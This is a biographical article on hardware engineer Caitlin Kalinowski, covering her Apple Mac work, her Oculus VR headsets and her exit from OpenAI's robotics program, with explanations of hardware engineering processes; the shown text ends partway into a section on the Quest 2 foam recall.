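# Caitlin Kalinowski's hardware career and the OpenAI robotics program she left

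## Who is Caitlin Kalinowski, and what does a hardware leader do?

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March 2026, after working on its robots for sixteen months. She objected to how the company had announced its late February agreement to deploy AI models on the US Defense Department's classified networks.

Kalinowski is an American mechanical engineer who has worked on consumer electronics for about two decades. She worked on Mac computers at Apple, then on VR headsets (which replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated one) at Oculus, which Facebook bought in 2014. At Meta, as Facebook is now called, she later led the hardware for AR glasses, which are see-through and add computer images to the wearer's view. In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI said she ran only hardware and operations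 within its Robotics Division, objecting to early reports of her resignation that often called her its head of robotics. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) used her formal title, member of technical staff, which AI companies give to junior and senior people alike. In August 2026 she joined Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, according to 钟's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026).

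### Early life and career

Kalinowski comes from Portsmouth, New Hampshire, according to Meta (2023). Her parents were both academics outside science and engineering. Her stepfather was an experimental physicist who told her about his lab at Stanford and the motorcycle he rode around California. She told Design World's *Women in Engineering* (2021) that she first noticed engineering as a field in middle school but didn't see it as her own path until her first year of high school.

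She went to Stanford to study product design and left after three years to join OQO, a small San Francisco company trying to fit a full Windows PC into a pocket-sized case. There she worked on the model 02. She then moved to Apple, returned to Stanford while working half-time, and received her bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 2007.

A director's profile on the website VectorShift gives the most detailed dates for what followed. The table below uses those dates, except for when she started at Apple and when she moved to Oculus, where other evidence is better.

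| Dates | Employer | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2005 to 2007 | OQO | Pocket computers |
| 2007 to January 2013 | Apple | Product design engineer; technical lead on the MacBook Air and Mac Pro |
| From February 2013 | Facebook | Hardware, including Bluetooth beacons |
| By August 2015, to March 2022 | Oculus, within Facebook | Head of product design, later head of VR hardware |
| March 2022 to July 2024 | Meta | Head of AR glasses hardware, including the Orion prototype |
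| November 2024 to March 2026 | OpenAI | Member of technical staff; robotics hardware and operations |
| From August 2026 | Anthropic | Technical staff |

VectorShift gives October 2005 as her start date at Apple. An older biography, InsiderTrades' *Caitlin Elizabeth Kalinowski net worth and biography*, lists Apple from 2007 to 2013 and a separate job from 2005 to 2007. The later start date matches her own account in a May 2026 podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why we're at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*, where she placed her Apple years between 2007 and the end of 2012. Mobile World Live, using her LinkedIn page, counted close to six years at Apple; an October 2005 start would make it more than seven. Somebody shortening the older biography probably counted her years at OQO as part of her time at Apple, though her half-time stint before graduation may also have confused the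 dates.

Some sources seem to date the start of Kalinowski's VR hardware leadership too early. VectorShift says she led VR hardware from February 2013, and Mobile World Live says she was in charge of VR devices for more than nine years. But Facebook did not announce its purchase of Oculus until March 2014, and she told Lenny's Newsletter that she was on Facebook's side when the acquisition happened. February 2013 looks like the month she joined Facebook, where her early work included Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters that let the Facebook app detect that a customer was in a particular shop. By August 2015 she was head of product design at Oculus. A conference biography from her time on AR glasses, Underline's *Caitlin Kalinowski*, says she led VR hardware for seven years, which also points to a start around 2015. Even that may be too early, since she became acting head of all Oculus hardware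 only in 2018.

Her longest-running outside post is on the board of Axon, which sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces. She joined in August 2019 as the seventh independent director (Rivers, 2019), and VectorShift still lists her there after her exit from OpenAI. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, told Critical Comms that he looked forward to her help with virtual reality training for police officers. Axon paid her $382,709 for 2025, mostly in stock. She has said that she chooses not to work for companies that create lethal technology. Axon markets the Taser as an alternative to a gun, so her board seat is compatible with that statement, though there is some tension between them.

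She is a director of the Institute of Contemporary Art in San Francisco and sits on the strategic board of Lesbians Who Tech & Allies, a large network for LGBTQ people in technology. She has served on the board of Wogrammer, a project that publishes interviews with women engineers. According to her HumanX speaker biography, *Caitlin Kalinowski*, she has also worked to bring girls into science and engineering and given guest lectures at Stanford's engineering and design schools.

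### How a hardware product gets made

A hardware leader is responsible for a physical product from the first list of requirements to the units that leave the factory. Almost everything later depends on those requirements, which include price, weight, size, and, for a VR headset, pixels per degree of the wearer's vision. In *Six Steps to Superior Product Prototyping*, Kalinowski calls them the non-negotiables and wants them settled before anyone builds a prototype. If a team aims for a $300 product and learns halfway through that it has to cost $150, much of the early work is wasted. She also likes the idea of an explicit exchange rate between goals, such as how many dollars it is worth spending to save one gram, which lets engineers settle many arguments without a meeting.

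Industrial designers decide what the product looks like and how it feels in the hand. Mechanical engineers, whom Apple calls product design engineers, use computer-aided design (CAD) software to turn that shape into parts that a factory can make and assemble. Electrical engineers choose the chips and lay out the circuit boards, and both groups' parts have to fit in the same very small space.

Early prototypes come in two kinds. A "looks like" model shows the intended shape and may not function. A "works like" model performs the function, and Kalinowski recommends leaving it ugly because time spent on its appearance is wasted. At this stage she buys parts off the shelf wherever she can. The working version must be able to shrink to fit the intended shape, and young companies often find out too late that theirs can't.

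Her other rule is to design the hardest part first, whereas most engineers start with the part they already know how to do. On one laptop, nobody was sure the cables would fit through the hinge, so the engineer in charge of the layout worked out how to split and route them before he finalized the hinge.

Next come the validation builds, which the industry knows by their initials:

1. **EVT, engineering validation test.** The team builds the product for the first time with everything that is supposed to be final, and checks that it works. In Kalinowski's description the parts already come off the tools that the factory will use for mass production. Other companies leave some of the tooling until the next build.
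2. **DVT, design validation test.** The team treats the design as finished and tries to break it, with drops, heat, humidity and thousands of openings and closings. Safety and radio certification usually happen around now.
3. **PVT, production validation test.** The factory runs its real assembly line at something close to real speed. The main measurement is yield, the share of units that come out good.

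Volume manufacturing comes next. Tooling, meaning the molds, dies and fixtures that shape and hold the parts, makes all this hard to reverse. A mold for a plastic part is a steel block with the part's shape cut into it. It is expensive and takes weeks to make, but each part then costs very little. A toolmaker can make the part thicker by cutting away more steel, but making it thinner requires welding metal back in or making a new mold.

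Volume brings a further difficulty, because no factory makes two parts exactly alike. Engineers therefore give each dimension a tolerance, the amount by which it may miss its target. Suppose the dimension varies along a bell curve and the tolerance is three standard deviations either way. Then 99.73% of parts pass, and in a run of a million about 2,700 fail. Errors also accumulate across an assembly. Seven parts in a row, each free to vary by 0.1 mm either way, can be off by 0.7 mm in the worst case. If the errors are independent, the usual estimate is 0.1 × √7, or about 0.26 mm. Kalinowski designs with the bad pairings in mind, since over millions of units the smallest copy of one part will sooner or later meet the largest copy of its neighbor. (She doesn't enjoy these calculations and hopes AI will take them over.)

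### Why late changes cost so much

Kalinowski explains how hardware differs from software by comparing it to compiling, the step that turns written code into a program that runs. A programmer can compile every hour, while a hardware team can "compile" only four or five times in a whole project, and each extra round adds roughly three to five months.

The first Oculus Quest headset is an example. To save money, the team had gone from five tracking cameras to four. The headset used the cameras to track its position in the room, which required precise information about where they sat relative to one another. The specification allowed an error of about 0.15 mm. Kalinowski's engineers read that as 0.15 mm in either direction, a range of 0.3 mm, but the computer vision team had meant 0.15 mm in total. Nobody noticed until around the engineering validation test (EVT), just before Christmas, when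 the head of the vision team told her that the headset could not determine its wearer's position.

To correct the mistake, the team had to change the architecture of the headset. They mounted the bottom two cameras on a shared bracket, which as Kalinowski remembers it had to be steel to hold the tolerance, and let the other two float. That meant a new part and a new material at the point in the schedule where, in her words, "you want the engineering to be done." If the mistake had been a wrong number in a program, the team could have corrected it that afternoon and sent the fix to every user overnight.

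They still kept the build and the launch on time, and she thinks the new layout was better. For a late change, this one did little harm. The problem would have been far worse after launch, because a software update can't move a camera. The company would have had to recall the headsets or leave the fault in place until the next model.

Her estimates for supply problems give a better idea of the usual setback. If the supplier of a die-cast metal part goes out of business, a replacement takes perhaps three months, or five at high volume. If a chip becomes unavailable, the team faces what she calls a catastrophic redesign, which means redesigning the circuit board, finding new suppliers, and repeating the production builds and reliability tests.

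### Physical AI, and how leading hardware differs from leading research

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, chiefly through robots. People use the term loosely. Kalinowski uses it for robots, self-driving cars, drones and automated manufacturing, while *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) applies it to a new way for scientists and manufacturers to operate their equipment.

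Headsets and robots share some technical problems, so moving from one to the other is a smaller step than it sounds. A VR headset and a robot moving through a kitchen both have to track their own position from camera images and judge how far away things are. Engineers also use headsets for teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, often to record examples for training a model.

In a robotics program, the AI researchers develop the model that decides how the robot should move. They train it, study its mistakes, change the data or the method, and train it again. When they have a better model, they can load it into existing robots. The hardware leader has to supply those robots, including their cameras, batteries, circuit boards and actuators (the geared motors that drive the joints). Even a single actuator for a prototype can take a month or two to arrive. She also has to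 consider whether the robot can be manufactured in quantity, a question researchers can put off for years if they have a few working prototypes.

Hardware teams also do some of the safety work. A good model makes a robot's arm less likely to hit somebody, but how much a collision hurts depends on the arm. Kalinowski points to the energy of the moving limb and of the spinning motor behind it, and to whether the surface gives way on contact. With the same software, a light, soft arm does less damage than a heavy, rigid one. She therefore singles out NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, whose designers moved mass inward toward the body.

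Hiring is difficult because she knows of nobody who has built millions of the kind of robots that interest her. She looked for people from self-driving cars, who already knew the sensors and the safety trade-offs, and for generalists who could design a robot from scratch. She wanted some people who had worked on robots and others who had taken a different product to high volume. Getting them all to work with AI researchers also took effort. She told Lenny's Newsletter that there is "a lot of miscommunication" between the two groups because their backgrounds are so different.

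## What did she work on at Apple?

At Apple, Kalinowski worked on the first MacBook Pro with a unibody (an enclosure whose main structure comes from one block of aluminum), the wedge-shaped MacBook Air, and the cylindrical Mac Pro. She told Lenny's Newsletter that she was "the thermal lead on the first MacBook Pro," the engineer in charge of cooling, and that she later led successive versions of the Air and the cylindrical Mac Pro. Large teams developed all three computers, and she called herself only a small part of the Mac's success in those years.

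She almost certainly meant the first unibody model when she said "the first MacBook Pro." Apple introduced the MacBook Pro line in January 2006, but she says she started there in 2007. The unibody version came out in October 2008. The summary that Lenny's Newsletter published with the interview also credits her with helping to engineer the original unibody MacBook Pro.

### Profiles and patents

Most profiles of Kalinowski repeat the same sentence about Apple, describing her as a technical lead on the Mac Pro and MacBook Air and part of the original unibody MacBook Pro team. Underline and Products That Count's *Turbocharge Product Development* both include it, and Training magazine's *Caitlin Kallinowski* prints it twice in a row. HumanX used it in a 2025 biography that still called her Facebook's hardware director for Oculus, directly under her newer title of member of technical staff. These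 four profiles copy one statement, which probably came from her, so together they are no stronger evidence than one. The statement agrees with what she says in interviews.

Matter's *The Drunken Walk, S2-E10* describes her less precisely as "one of the lead designers on the MacBook Air." She was a product design engineer, so the industrial designers were responsible for the laptop's shape.

Patents are better evidence, because US law requires each named inventor to have contributed to the idea behind at least one claim. Patent Leaderboard's *Caitlin Elizabeth Kalinowski* lists 44 patents, 30 of them from Apple. Of the 25 most recent, 18 are Apple patents on desktop computers and their housings, and two are on a laptop. The total overstates her output, because a company can keep filing new claims on the same original description. Apple received another "Desktop electronic device" patent with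 her name on it in June 2025, twelve years after she left.

The patents also give some idea of the teams' size. The laptop patents have 19 inventors and the "Desktop electronic device" patents have 18, but the lists don't show which idea was hers. Many other people, including the engineers at the factories, worked on these machines without inventing anything patentable.

### How Apple made a laptop from one block

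Before the unibody, a MacBook Pro's case was assembled from several parts. According to AppleInsider's *Apple details new MacBook manufacturing process*, a thin, bowl-shaped shell contained an internal skeleton that held the components. A separate bezel lay on top, with screws along the sides and back. Plastic gaskets compensated for small mismatches between the pieces.

Apple first tried another method on the original MacBook Air, in January 2008. At the company's notebook event that October, Jonathan Ive, the design chief who much later worked with OpenAI on consumer devices, explained how his team had made the Air's palm rest. They started with a thick piece of aluminum and removed material, which gave them a part both lighter and stronger, as ABC News' *Live Blog* (2008) recorded. Apple then extended the method to the MacBook and the 15-inch MacBook Pro. The process goes roughly like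 this:

1. **Extrusion.** A press forces aluminum through a shaped opening, which produces a long piece with the same cross-section all the way along. The factory cuts it into blocks.
2. **Rough cutting.** A computer-controlled (CNC) milling machine removes most of the unwanted metal.
3. **Finer milling.** Further passes form the internal structure, the keyboard holes, and the small scoop where a thumb opens the lid. AppleInsider counted 13 milling operations in all.
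4. **Laser piercing.** A laser makes some of the holes, a step that TechRadar's *7 things you should know about the MacBook's magnificent unibody* includes alongside milling and drilling.
5. **Anodizing.** An electrochemical bath grows a hard layer of aluminum oxide on the surface.

The MacBook Air part started as a slab of more than 2.5 pounds and ended up weighing less than a quarter of a pound. Over 90% of the metal came off as scrap, which Apple said it collected, cleaned and recycled.

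A flat plate's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness, so a plate half as thick is an eighth as stiff. An engineer who uses thin sheet to save weight has to fasten a skeleton to it. With milling, the engineer can leave ribs where the case needs stiffness and thin the metal in between. The ribs and the wall are one piece, so no joint between them can shift or work loose.

The new 15-inch MacBook Pro was slightly thinner and slightly heavier than the model it replaced. Apple's *New MacBook Family Redefines Notebook Design* (2008) lists it at 0.95 inches thick and 5.5 pounds, and Apple had listed the older model at 1.0 inch and 5.4 pounds. The 13-inch aluminum MacBook was also 0.95 inches thick and weighed 4.5 pounds. These figures support Apple's claim of a more robust laptop better than its claim of a thinner one.

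Kalinowski's job included thermal work. The 15-inch case had to cool a processor running at up to 2.8 GHz and two graphics chips, one to save battery power and a faster one for performance.

A unibody laptop still has a separate bottom cover and lid, so Ive's statement that one part had replaced all the others was true only of the main structure. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Apple MacBook Pro 14-inch A2918 Laptop* found a top, a bottom and an internal enclosure in a much later MacBook Pro. Together they cost $115.85, or 70% of the cost of all the non-electronic parts.

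Machining time is one reason for the expense. Each case occupies a milling machine while it is being cut, so doubling a factory's output requires about twice as many machines. Apple found a cheaper method for the $599 MacBook Neo in 2026. Its head of industrial design, Molly Anderson, explained in Dezeen's *We're certainly not making any compromises on the design* that the factory flattens an extrusion, then uses heat and pressure to form it into nearly the final shape, leaving only the fine machining. This halves the aluminum used and greatly reduces machining time. Apple still cuts the MacBook Air and Pro bodies out of extrusions.

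### The wedge-shaped MacBook Air

Kalinowski didn't work on the MacBook Air that Steve Jobs pulled out of an envelope. She remembers it as a fairly low-volume machine that proved "you can CNC a computer." It was 0.16 inches thick at its thinnest point and 0.76 at its thickest, and it weighed three pounds. Its ports were behind a small fold-out door on the side.

Kalinowski worked on the next Air design, which Apple released in October 2010 and sold in much larger numbers. *Portable computing device*, by Degner, Abraham and colleagues including Kalinowski, describes a wedge-shaped top case with a trough along the edge where the bottom case attaches. The shape of that edge matters because a wedge leaves very little height for a joint at its thin end. The claims also cover a hinge that fits within the body and carries wires to the display. That resembles the problem in her story about routing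 cables through a laptop hinge, although she didn't name the laptop. MacTech (2012) linked the design to the MacBook Air and reported that Apple had won the patent, but the number it gave belongs to a published application.

The team mainly wanted to reduce weight and size, and it gave up features to do so. Kalinowski gave the example of the ambient light sensor, which measures the brightness of the room. She said the sensor no longer made sense once the team was machining the case. Presumably it wasn't worth another opening and the space behind it.

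High volume also made her more careful. In her interview on prototyping, Kalinowski said she could take more risks on an early VR headset than on the Air because the smaller run made problems easier to fix. On a cautious project, she wants engineers to check one another's assumptions, such as whether the battery has enough room to swell and whether an outside laboratory has confirmed that a part meets its flame rating. She would also test the material again three months into production, in case the manufacturer had switched to something cheaper without saying so.

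### The cylindrical Mac Pro

Kalinowski worked on the black cylindrical Mac Pro, which was much smaller than the aluminum towers that preceded it. Apple previewed it in June 2013 and began selling it that December. She had left Apple by the start of that year, so others finished developing it.

The industrial designers wanted the cylinder to be very narrow, so the heat sink, the block of metal that draws heat from the chips and passes it to the air, had to be narrow too. With a smaller heat sink, the fan had to pull more air through to cool the processor, which made the computer louder, but Apple wanted it to be both fast and quiet.

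*Computer thermal system* (Degner, Prather and colleagues, 2015), a patent with 15 inventors including Kalinowski, describes the solution. The heat sink is a triangular tube that stands upright in the middle of the cylinder, with the hot chips against its three outer faces and metal fins across the inside. The triangular shape also solves much of the packing problem, because flat, rectangular circuit boards fit around it more easily than against a curved wall. Other boards can be round, to match the ends of the cylinder.

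A single fan at the top pulls air in through vents around the base. A baffle splits the air into two streams. One goes up the middle, through the fins, and the other passes between the core and the housing, cooling the components and keeping the outside comfortable to touch. The fan brings the streams back together and pushes the air out of the top, where a lip that also serves as a handle directs the air and noise away from the user.

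The fan can fill at least 85% of the cylinder's internal cross-section. For fans of the same shape, airflow is proportional to speed times the cube of the diameter, so a fan twice as wide can move the same amount of air at an eighth of the speed, with much less noise. A narrower cylinder made the cooling worse because it shrank both the heat sink and the fan.

The patent also has figures for airflow and noise, though they describe a design and aren't measurements of the computer that Apple sold:

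| Conditions | Airflow, cubic feet per minute | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light use | 15 to 20 | Not given |
| Heavy use at room temperature | 25 to 30 | About 35 dBA |
| Heavy use in a hotter room | 35 to 40 or more | 40 dBA or more |

Air flowing through a machine at 30 cubic feet per minute removes about 340 watts of heat if it warms by 20°C. Halving the flow would halve the heat removed, unless the air left the machine hotter.

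Kalinowski says Apple handled the conflict by letting each team push as hard as it could for its own goal before compromising. One group fought for a small diameter, the thermal team for processor performance, and the audio team for a limit on fan noise. She learned to visit every team before a major decision and get its agreement, so that the meeting only had to confirm the outcome. To do that, she had to understand each team's technical reasons, because there was no use telling antenna engineers to move an antenna to a place where it wouldn't work.

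The heat sink and inner enclosure were supposed to be a single extruded piece of aluminum, which the industrial designers badly wanted, but after many attempts the engineers still couldn't make it. Matt Casebolt, who is also an inventor on the thermal patent, decided to stop trying and split it into two pieces. Kalinowski thinks he was right. Her test is whether successive attempts are getting closer to the goal. If the first four give similar results, all far from the goal, the team has made a wrong assumption, and a fifth attempt along the same lines is unlikely to help.

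The Mac Pro's outer housing required a different process from the MacBook's. *A closer look at Apple's Mac Pro production process* (2013) includes commentator Koenig's analysis of Apple's factory video. He noted that cutting the cylinder from a huge piece of aluminum would have wasted a lot of metal. The factory instead used deep drawing, in which a press pulls metal into a hollow shape, to get close to the final form in a couple of operations. A lathe then brought the cylinder to its exact dimensions. Workers polished it before cutting the opening for the ports because, as Cult of Mac explained, polishing afterward would have spoiled the cut edges, and the edges would have torn the cloth polishing wheels. Anodizing came last.

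The design proved hard to update. In 2017 Apple executives told reporters that they had built its cooling around two graphics chips of moderate power and couldn't adapt it to a single, much hotter one. Kalinowski had left Apple four years earlier, and she may not have chosen the chips.

### What she says she learned there

She credits Apple with teaching her to think about risk and about decisions that depend on one another. Hardware was central to the company, and its engineers were expected to consider even the parts that no customer would see. Jobs used to compare this to a cabinetmaker finishing the back of a cabinet. Kalinowski sees a practical benefit as well as an aesthetic one, because a team that has to justify every internal part learns what the part is for. She also remembers being motivated, as a young engineer, by hearing that her work wasn't good enough.

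Early in her career, she also had to do less exciting work, such as designing custom screws, making two-dimensional drawings for everything, and calculating tolerances.

On iteration, her main example is the MacBook's trackpad. In a talk that Mind the Product's *The Craft of Prototyping by Caitlin Kalinowski* (2017) summarizes, she said it took 50 iterations to get the feel right. Her rule is to spend the most attempts on whatever the customer touches most, which on a laptop means the trackpad and then the keyboard. (She didn't work directly on Apple's notoriously unreliable butterfly keyboard, which came out after she left.)

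Kalinowski wants most of the engineering effort on a product to come early. Doug Field, then an Apple vice president, had a graph showing that this effort usually peaks just before a product ships, when changes are riskiest, and he wanted the peak near the beginning. She learned from two other Apple managers, Kate Bergeron and Shelly Goldberg, to do any known task immediately, even with time left on the schedule, because some surprise would need that time later.

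Factory work was part of the job too. Apple's *Product Design Engineer*, a more recent job advertisement for the Mac team, lists up to 20% travel in Asia to support factory builds. Kalinowski says she helped transfer engineering knowledge to Asia as American companies moved production there. She also learned to react carefully to bad news, especially from suppliers. If a manager gets angry or does nothing, she says, people stop reporting problems.

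## Which virtual reality headsets did she help build at Oculus?

Kalinowski's teams worked on the Oculus Rift and its Touch controllers, and then on the Go, Quest and Quest 2. The Rift S also came out while she was leading VR hardware, but her part in it is less clear.

She was working in Facebook's infrastructure group when the company bought Oculus. Somebody showed her an early Rift, and it "blew my mind," she said in Meta's *Meet Caitlin K, Director of VR Hardware for Reality Labs* (2019). Soon afterward she moved to lead the mechanical engineers for Oculus products.

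| Product | On sale | Launch price | Main engineering change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rift | March 2016 | $599 | First consumer model; infrared tracking lights hidden under fabric |
| Touch | December 2016 | $199 | A tracked controller for each hand |
| Go | May 2018 | $199 | Computer built into the headset |
| Rift S | May 2019 | $399 | Cameras on the headset instead of outside sensors; still needs a PC |
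| Quest | May 2019 | $399 | Built-in computer, with full tracking of head and hands |
| Quest 2 | October 2020 | $299 | Redesign for lower cost, with a faster chip and sharper display |

HumanX's biography of her lists four of these headsets but omits the Rift S, perhaps because Lenovo helped design it and manufactured it. Lenny's Newsletter credits her with leading the teams behind every generation of Quest. That is probably too generous, because Quest 3 went on sale in October 2023, nineteen months after she moved to AR glasses. But she has said that a headset can take up to three years to develop, so work on Quest 3 may have started under her.

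### What makes a headset difficult

A VR headset holds a display a few centimeters from the eyes, too close to focus on. A lens in front of each eye makes the picture seem farther away. In Facebook's *Five Years of VR* (2021), Michael Abrash, chief scientist of the company's VR and AR division, puts the apparent distance at roughly 1.5 meters. The lens also spreads the picture over much of the wearer's view, which makes individual pixels easier to see. The Rift's 1,080 horizontal pixels per eye covered about 90 degrees, or 12 pixels per degree, compared with the 60 or so needed to match 20/20 vision.

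A headset's lenses have to line up with the wearer's pupils, and the distance between pupils varies from person to person. On the Rift, an industrial designer worked out how to cradle the lenses in fabric so that a gear mechanism could move them. Digital Trends' *Oculus Connect 2 talks the challenge of VR hardware* covered the 2015 developer conference where Kalinowski and a colleague, Stephanie Lue, described this work.

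When the wearer's head turns, the picture has to shift almost immediately. If the head turns at 100 degrees per second and the new image arrives 50 milliseconds late, the virtual room is 5 degrees out of place, or 60 pixels on a Rift, and seems to swim. Engineers usually aim for a delay of 20 milliseconds or less, which cuts the error to 2 degrees, and software reduces it further by predicting where the head will be. At the Rift's 90 frames per second, drawing a single frame can take 11 of the 20 milliseconds. Headsets in 2014 ran more slowly, and the Lucasfilm studio ILMxLAB kept motion sickness pills in its demo room.

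The computer also needs to know where the head is. Motion sensors inside the headset react quickly, but their small errors accumulate, so a camera has to correct them. The Rift used outside-in tracking, in which a sensor on the desk detected infrared LEDs on the headset and software calculated the headset's position from their pattern. This requires fairly little computing, but it only works while the headset is in the sensors' view. AnandTech's *Oculus Touch Controllers Shipping In December for $199* explained that two sensors lacked the range and field of view to cover a whole room. Anyone who wanted to walk around had to buy a third for $79.

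Inside-out tracking uses cameras on the headset that face the room. Software picks out fixed details, such as the corner of a table, and uses their movement from frame to frame to build a map and find the headset's place in it. Engineers call this SLAM, for simultaneous localization and mapping. The wearer doesn't have to set up any sensors, but the headset needs more computing power and precisely placed cameras. If a camera tilts by a tenth of a degree, an object two meters away appears about 3.5 mm from its true position.

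Weight is a bigger problem on the face than in the hand because it pulls the head forward. On the Rift, Kalinowski's team balanced the straps to keep the pressure at the back. A built-in computer makes a headset harder to keep comfortable, since it needs a battery and its chip gives off heat near the wearer's skin. The Go's battery lasted about two hours for games and up to two and a half for video, according to iClarified's *Oculus Go Standalone VR Headset Now Available*.

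### The Rift and its late controllers

Around the time of the acquisition, Oculus had a prototype called Crescent Bay, with infrared LEDs visible on the outside. Kalinowski remembers a serious discussion about mass-producing it as it was. The company decided instead to hide the LEDs under fabric, which looked better but put material between the LEDs and the tracking sensor. Most fabrics let the light through straight ahead but blocked too much at an angle, so the sensor would have lost the headset as the wearer turned. Suppliers couldn't tell the engineers how their materials would affect tracking, so the team had to develop its own measuring tools.

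Kalinowski thinks the fabric-covered Rift helped show that VR could be a consumer product. Atman Binstock, the chief architect of Oculus, told Facebook in 2021 that the fabric probably hadn't been worth the time, given how well Quest 2 was doing without it. Quest 2's success is good evidence that buyers didn't need a headset to feel like clothing. But the Rift's engineers also used the fabric to hide tracking LEDs, which the Quest 2 headset didn't have.

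The Rift had to make wearers feel that they were really in the virtual place, and it had to fit a wide range of adult faces. Kalinowski says Oculus would not have shipped it otherwise.

An Oculus co-founder had predicted that the headset would cost $300 to $400, but the company announced a price of $599 in January 2016, which Fortune (2016) noted was almost double. Buyers also needed a powerful PC. Kalinowski describes a similar problem inside the company, where staff joked that once somebody put an early price estimate on a slide, everyone treated it as the real price for the next year. She prefers not to give a price until the team is ready to stand by it.

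The Touch controllers had to fit hands from the 5th percentile of women to the 95th percentile of men, without the user's grip covering the LEDs. The industrial designers made hundreds of rough models from sticks, clay and crumpled paper. Kalinowski's engineers worked on the shape and the electronics in separate prototypes, then combined them once they knew how much space they had. By the engineering validation test, they only had to adjust the diameter of the outer ring.

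The Touch controllers missed the Rift's launch. Oculus had planned to ship them in the first half of 2016 but postponed them to the second half, saying it was improving comfort, reliability and the recognition of hand poses. In the meantime, the Rift came with an Xbox gamepad. Kalinowski later said she wasn't sure everyone had realized that the controllers needed to be ready for the launch, or how much having hands in VR would matter.

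A demonstration called Toybox convinced her. In it, two people in different places could see each other's heads and hands and play with virtual toys. She called it a hundred times more interesting than the headset alone. Touch finally went on sale that December, bringing the price of the full set to $798, according to Engadget's *Oculus Touch to launch on December 6th for $199* (2016).

### From the Rift to the Quest

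The Go was a step toward a standalone Rift. It used a phone processor and needed no PC, but it tracked only which way the wearer's head was turned, so leaning forward didn't bring anything closer. It had one simple controller, and people mostly used it to watch video. The Quest had to restore the Rift's freedom of movement and its tracking of both hands, without the PC.

| | Rift with Touch (2016) | Quest (2019) |
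| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the head | 470 g, plus the pull of a cable | 571 g |
| Processor | In a PC, with an Nvidia GTX 970 graphics card or equivalent | Qualcomm Snapdragon 835, in the headset |
| Display, per eye | 1,080 × 1,200 pixels, 90 Hz | 1,440 × 1,600 pixels, 72 Hz |
| Tracking | Sensors placed in the room | Four cameras on the headset |
| Launch price | $798, plus a PC | $399, controllers included |

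The price difference was larger than it looks. Digital Trends' *Everything you need to know about the Oculus Rift pre-order* listed PC bundles for the Rift starting at $1,500, so a new buyer who also wanted Touch would have paid about $1,700 in 2016. Price cuts had narrowed the gap by the time the Quest came out.

Power was the tightest limit. Nvidia rated the GTX 970 alone at 145 watts. The Quest's battery held about 14 watt-hours and lasted two to three hours, so the entire headset, including displays and cameras, ran on 5 to 7 watts. Its displays showed 42% more pixels per second than the Rift's (2,880 × 1,600 × 72, against 2,160 × 1,200 × 90). The lower refresh rate helped a little, because it allowed 13.9 milliseconds per frame instead of 11.1. Developers made up most of the difference by simplifying their scenes and drawing fewer pixels than the display could show. The power the headset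 used turned into heat in front of the wearer's face, so the Quest needed a small fan.

Many people at Oculus doubted that inside-out tracking could work on a phone chip, and Kalinowski says she hadn't known that such chips could handle VR at all. Mark Zuckerberg was more optimistic. Days after agreeing to buy Oculus, he called Oskar Linde, whose Swedish startup 13th Lab had used SLAM in a phone app, and described a device very like the Quest. Facebook bought 13th Lab. Linde's team attached two cameras to a Crescent Bay headset. The setup worked better than they expected, and Linde then wrote an outline for a product with four cameras.

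He also set a tolerance of less than 0.02 mm for the cameras' optical centers. The headset had to hold the cameras still even after a drop, and the software corrected for any remaining variation.

The game Beat Saber, in which players slice flying blocks in time to music, exposed two more problems. Linde recorded almost 30 g of acceleration while playing it, but the motion sensor the team had chosen could measure only 16 g, so they had to replace it. Expert players also scored lower on the Quest than they should have, given their skill. Jenny Spurlock, an engineering director, compared her own scores on the headsets and found a small gap between the Rift and the Rift S but a large one between the Rift and the Quest. The Rift S also used inside-out tracking, so the fault had to be in the Quest's version of it. The team rewrote most of the controller tracking software about five months before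 launch.

The Quest was 101 grams heavier than the Rift. Its battery and computer were both in front of the face, and many reviewers found it front-heavy.

### Scaling production and cutting the price

When Facebook bought Oculus, the company was good at building things quickly. Its early engineers had met on forums for people who turned game consoles into portable ones. For one developer kit, they bought circuits from three people in a warehouse, one of whom sometimes delivered them by motorcycle. Kalinowski told Lenny's Newsletter that the challenge with the first Rift was to keep that speed while raising yields and volumes and reducing the cost.

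When speed matters most, Kalinowski asks engineers to rank every design problem that worries them, then tears off the list below the fifth item and hands back the top five. She also keeps a list of faults to fix in the next model, because engineers find it easier to release a product if they know they will get another chance to fix them.

For Quest 2, the team reversed the priorities of the first Rift and redesigned nearly the whole product to lower its price. The headset had one LCD panel instead of two OLED displays, three fixed lens positions instead of a slider, and a cloth strap instead of a semi-rigid one. It was also lighter than the Quest, at 503 grams, and had a sharper picture and a faster chip.

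Kalinowski says the savings included removing cameras, but Quest and Quest 2 both shipped with four tracking cameras. She may have been comparing them with an earlier design, or with the Rift S, which had five. Anna Kozminski, a software program manager, remembers that Quest 2's lighter frame left some of its sensors "floating." Kalinowski tells a story about a late change to the camera mounts on the first Quest. That sounds like the same problem, so the change may have happened on Quest 2.

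The pandemic made an ambitious schedule nearly impossible, according to Binstock. Kalinowski recalls that a company she was working with then, presumably Facebook, had to buy memory chips in advance.

Kalinowski considers price the most important feature of Quest 2, which she calls the best-selling VR headset ever. Engineering may not fully explain the $299 price, because Meta raised it by $100 in August 2022, after she had left VR, and blamed the cost of making and shipping the headset.

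She had expected VR to take off about two and a half years before Quest 2. In 2021 she attributed her mistake to being an expert in products but not in ecosystems, which also need games, marketing, and friends who own a headset. By 2026 she was calling VR gaming a niche, and she suspected that people find it hard to be sociable with their faces covered.

### The Quest 2 recall

The worst product failure of her time in charge involved the foam against the wearer's face. Some Quest 2 owners developed rashes, swelling or hives. According to Meta's *Customer Support Update for Quest 2 Foam Interface*, the company at first said that about 0.01% of users had reported such reactions. In April 2021 Meta said it had found no contamination, only traces of substances normal in manufacturing, which it had reduced further.

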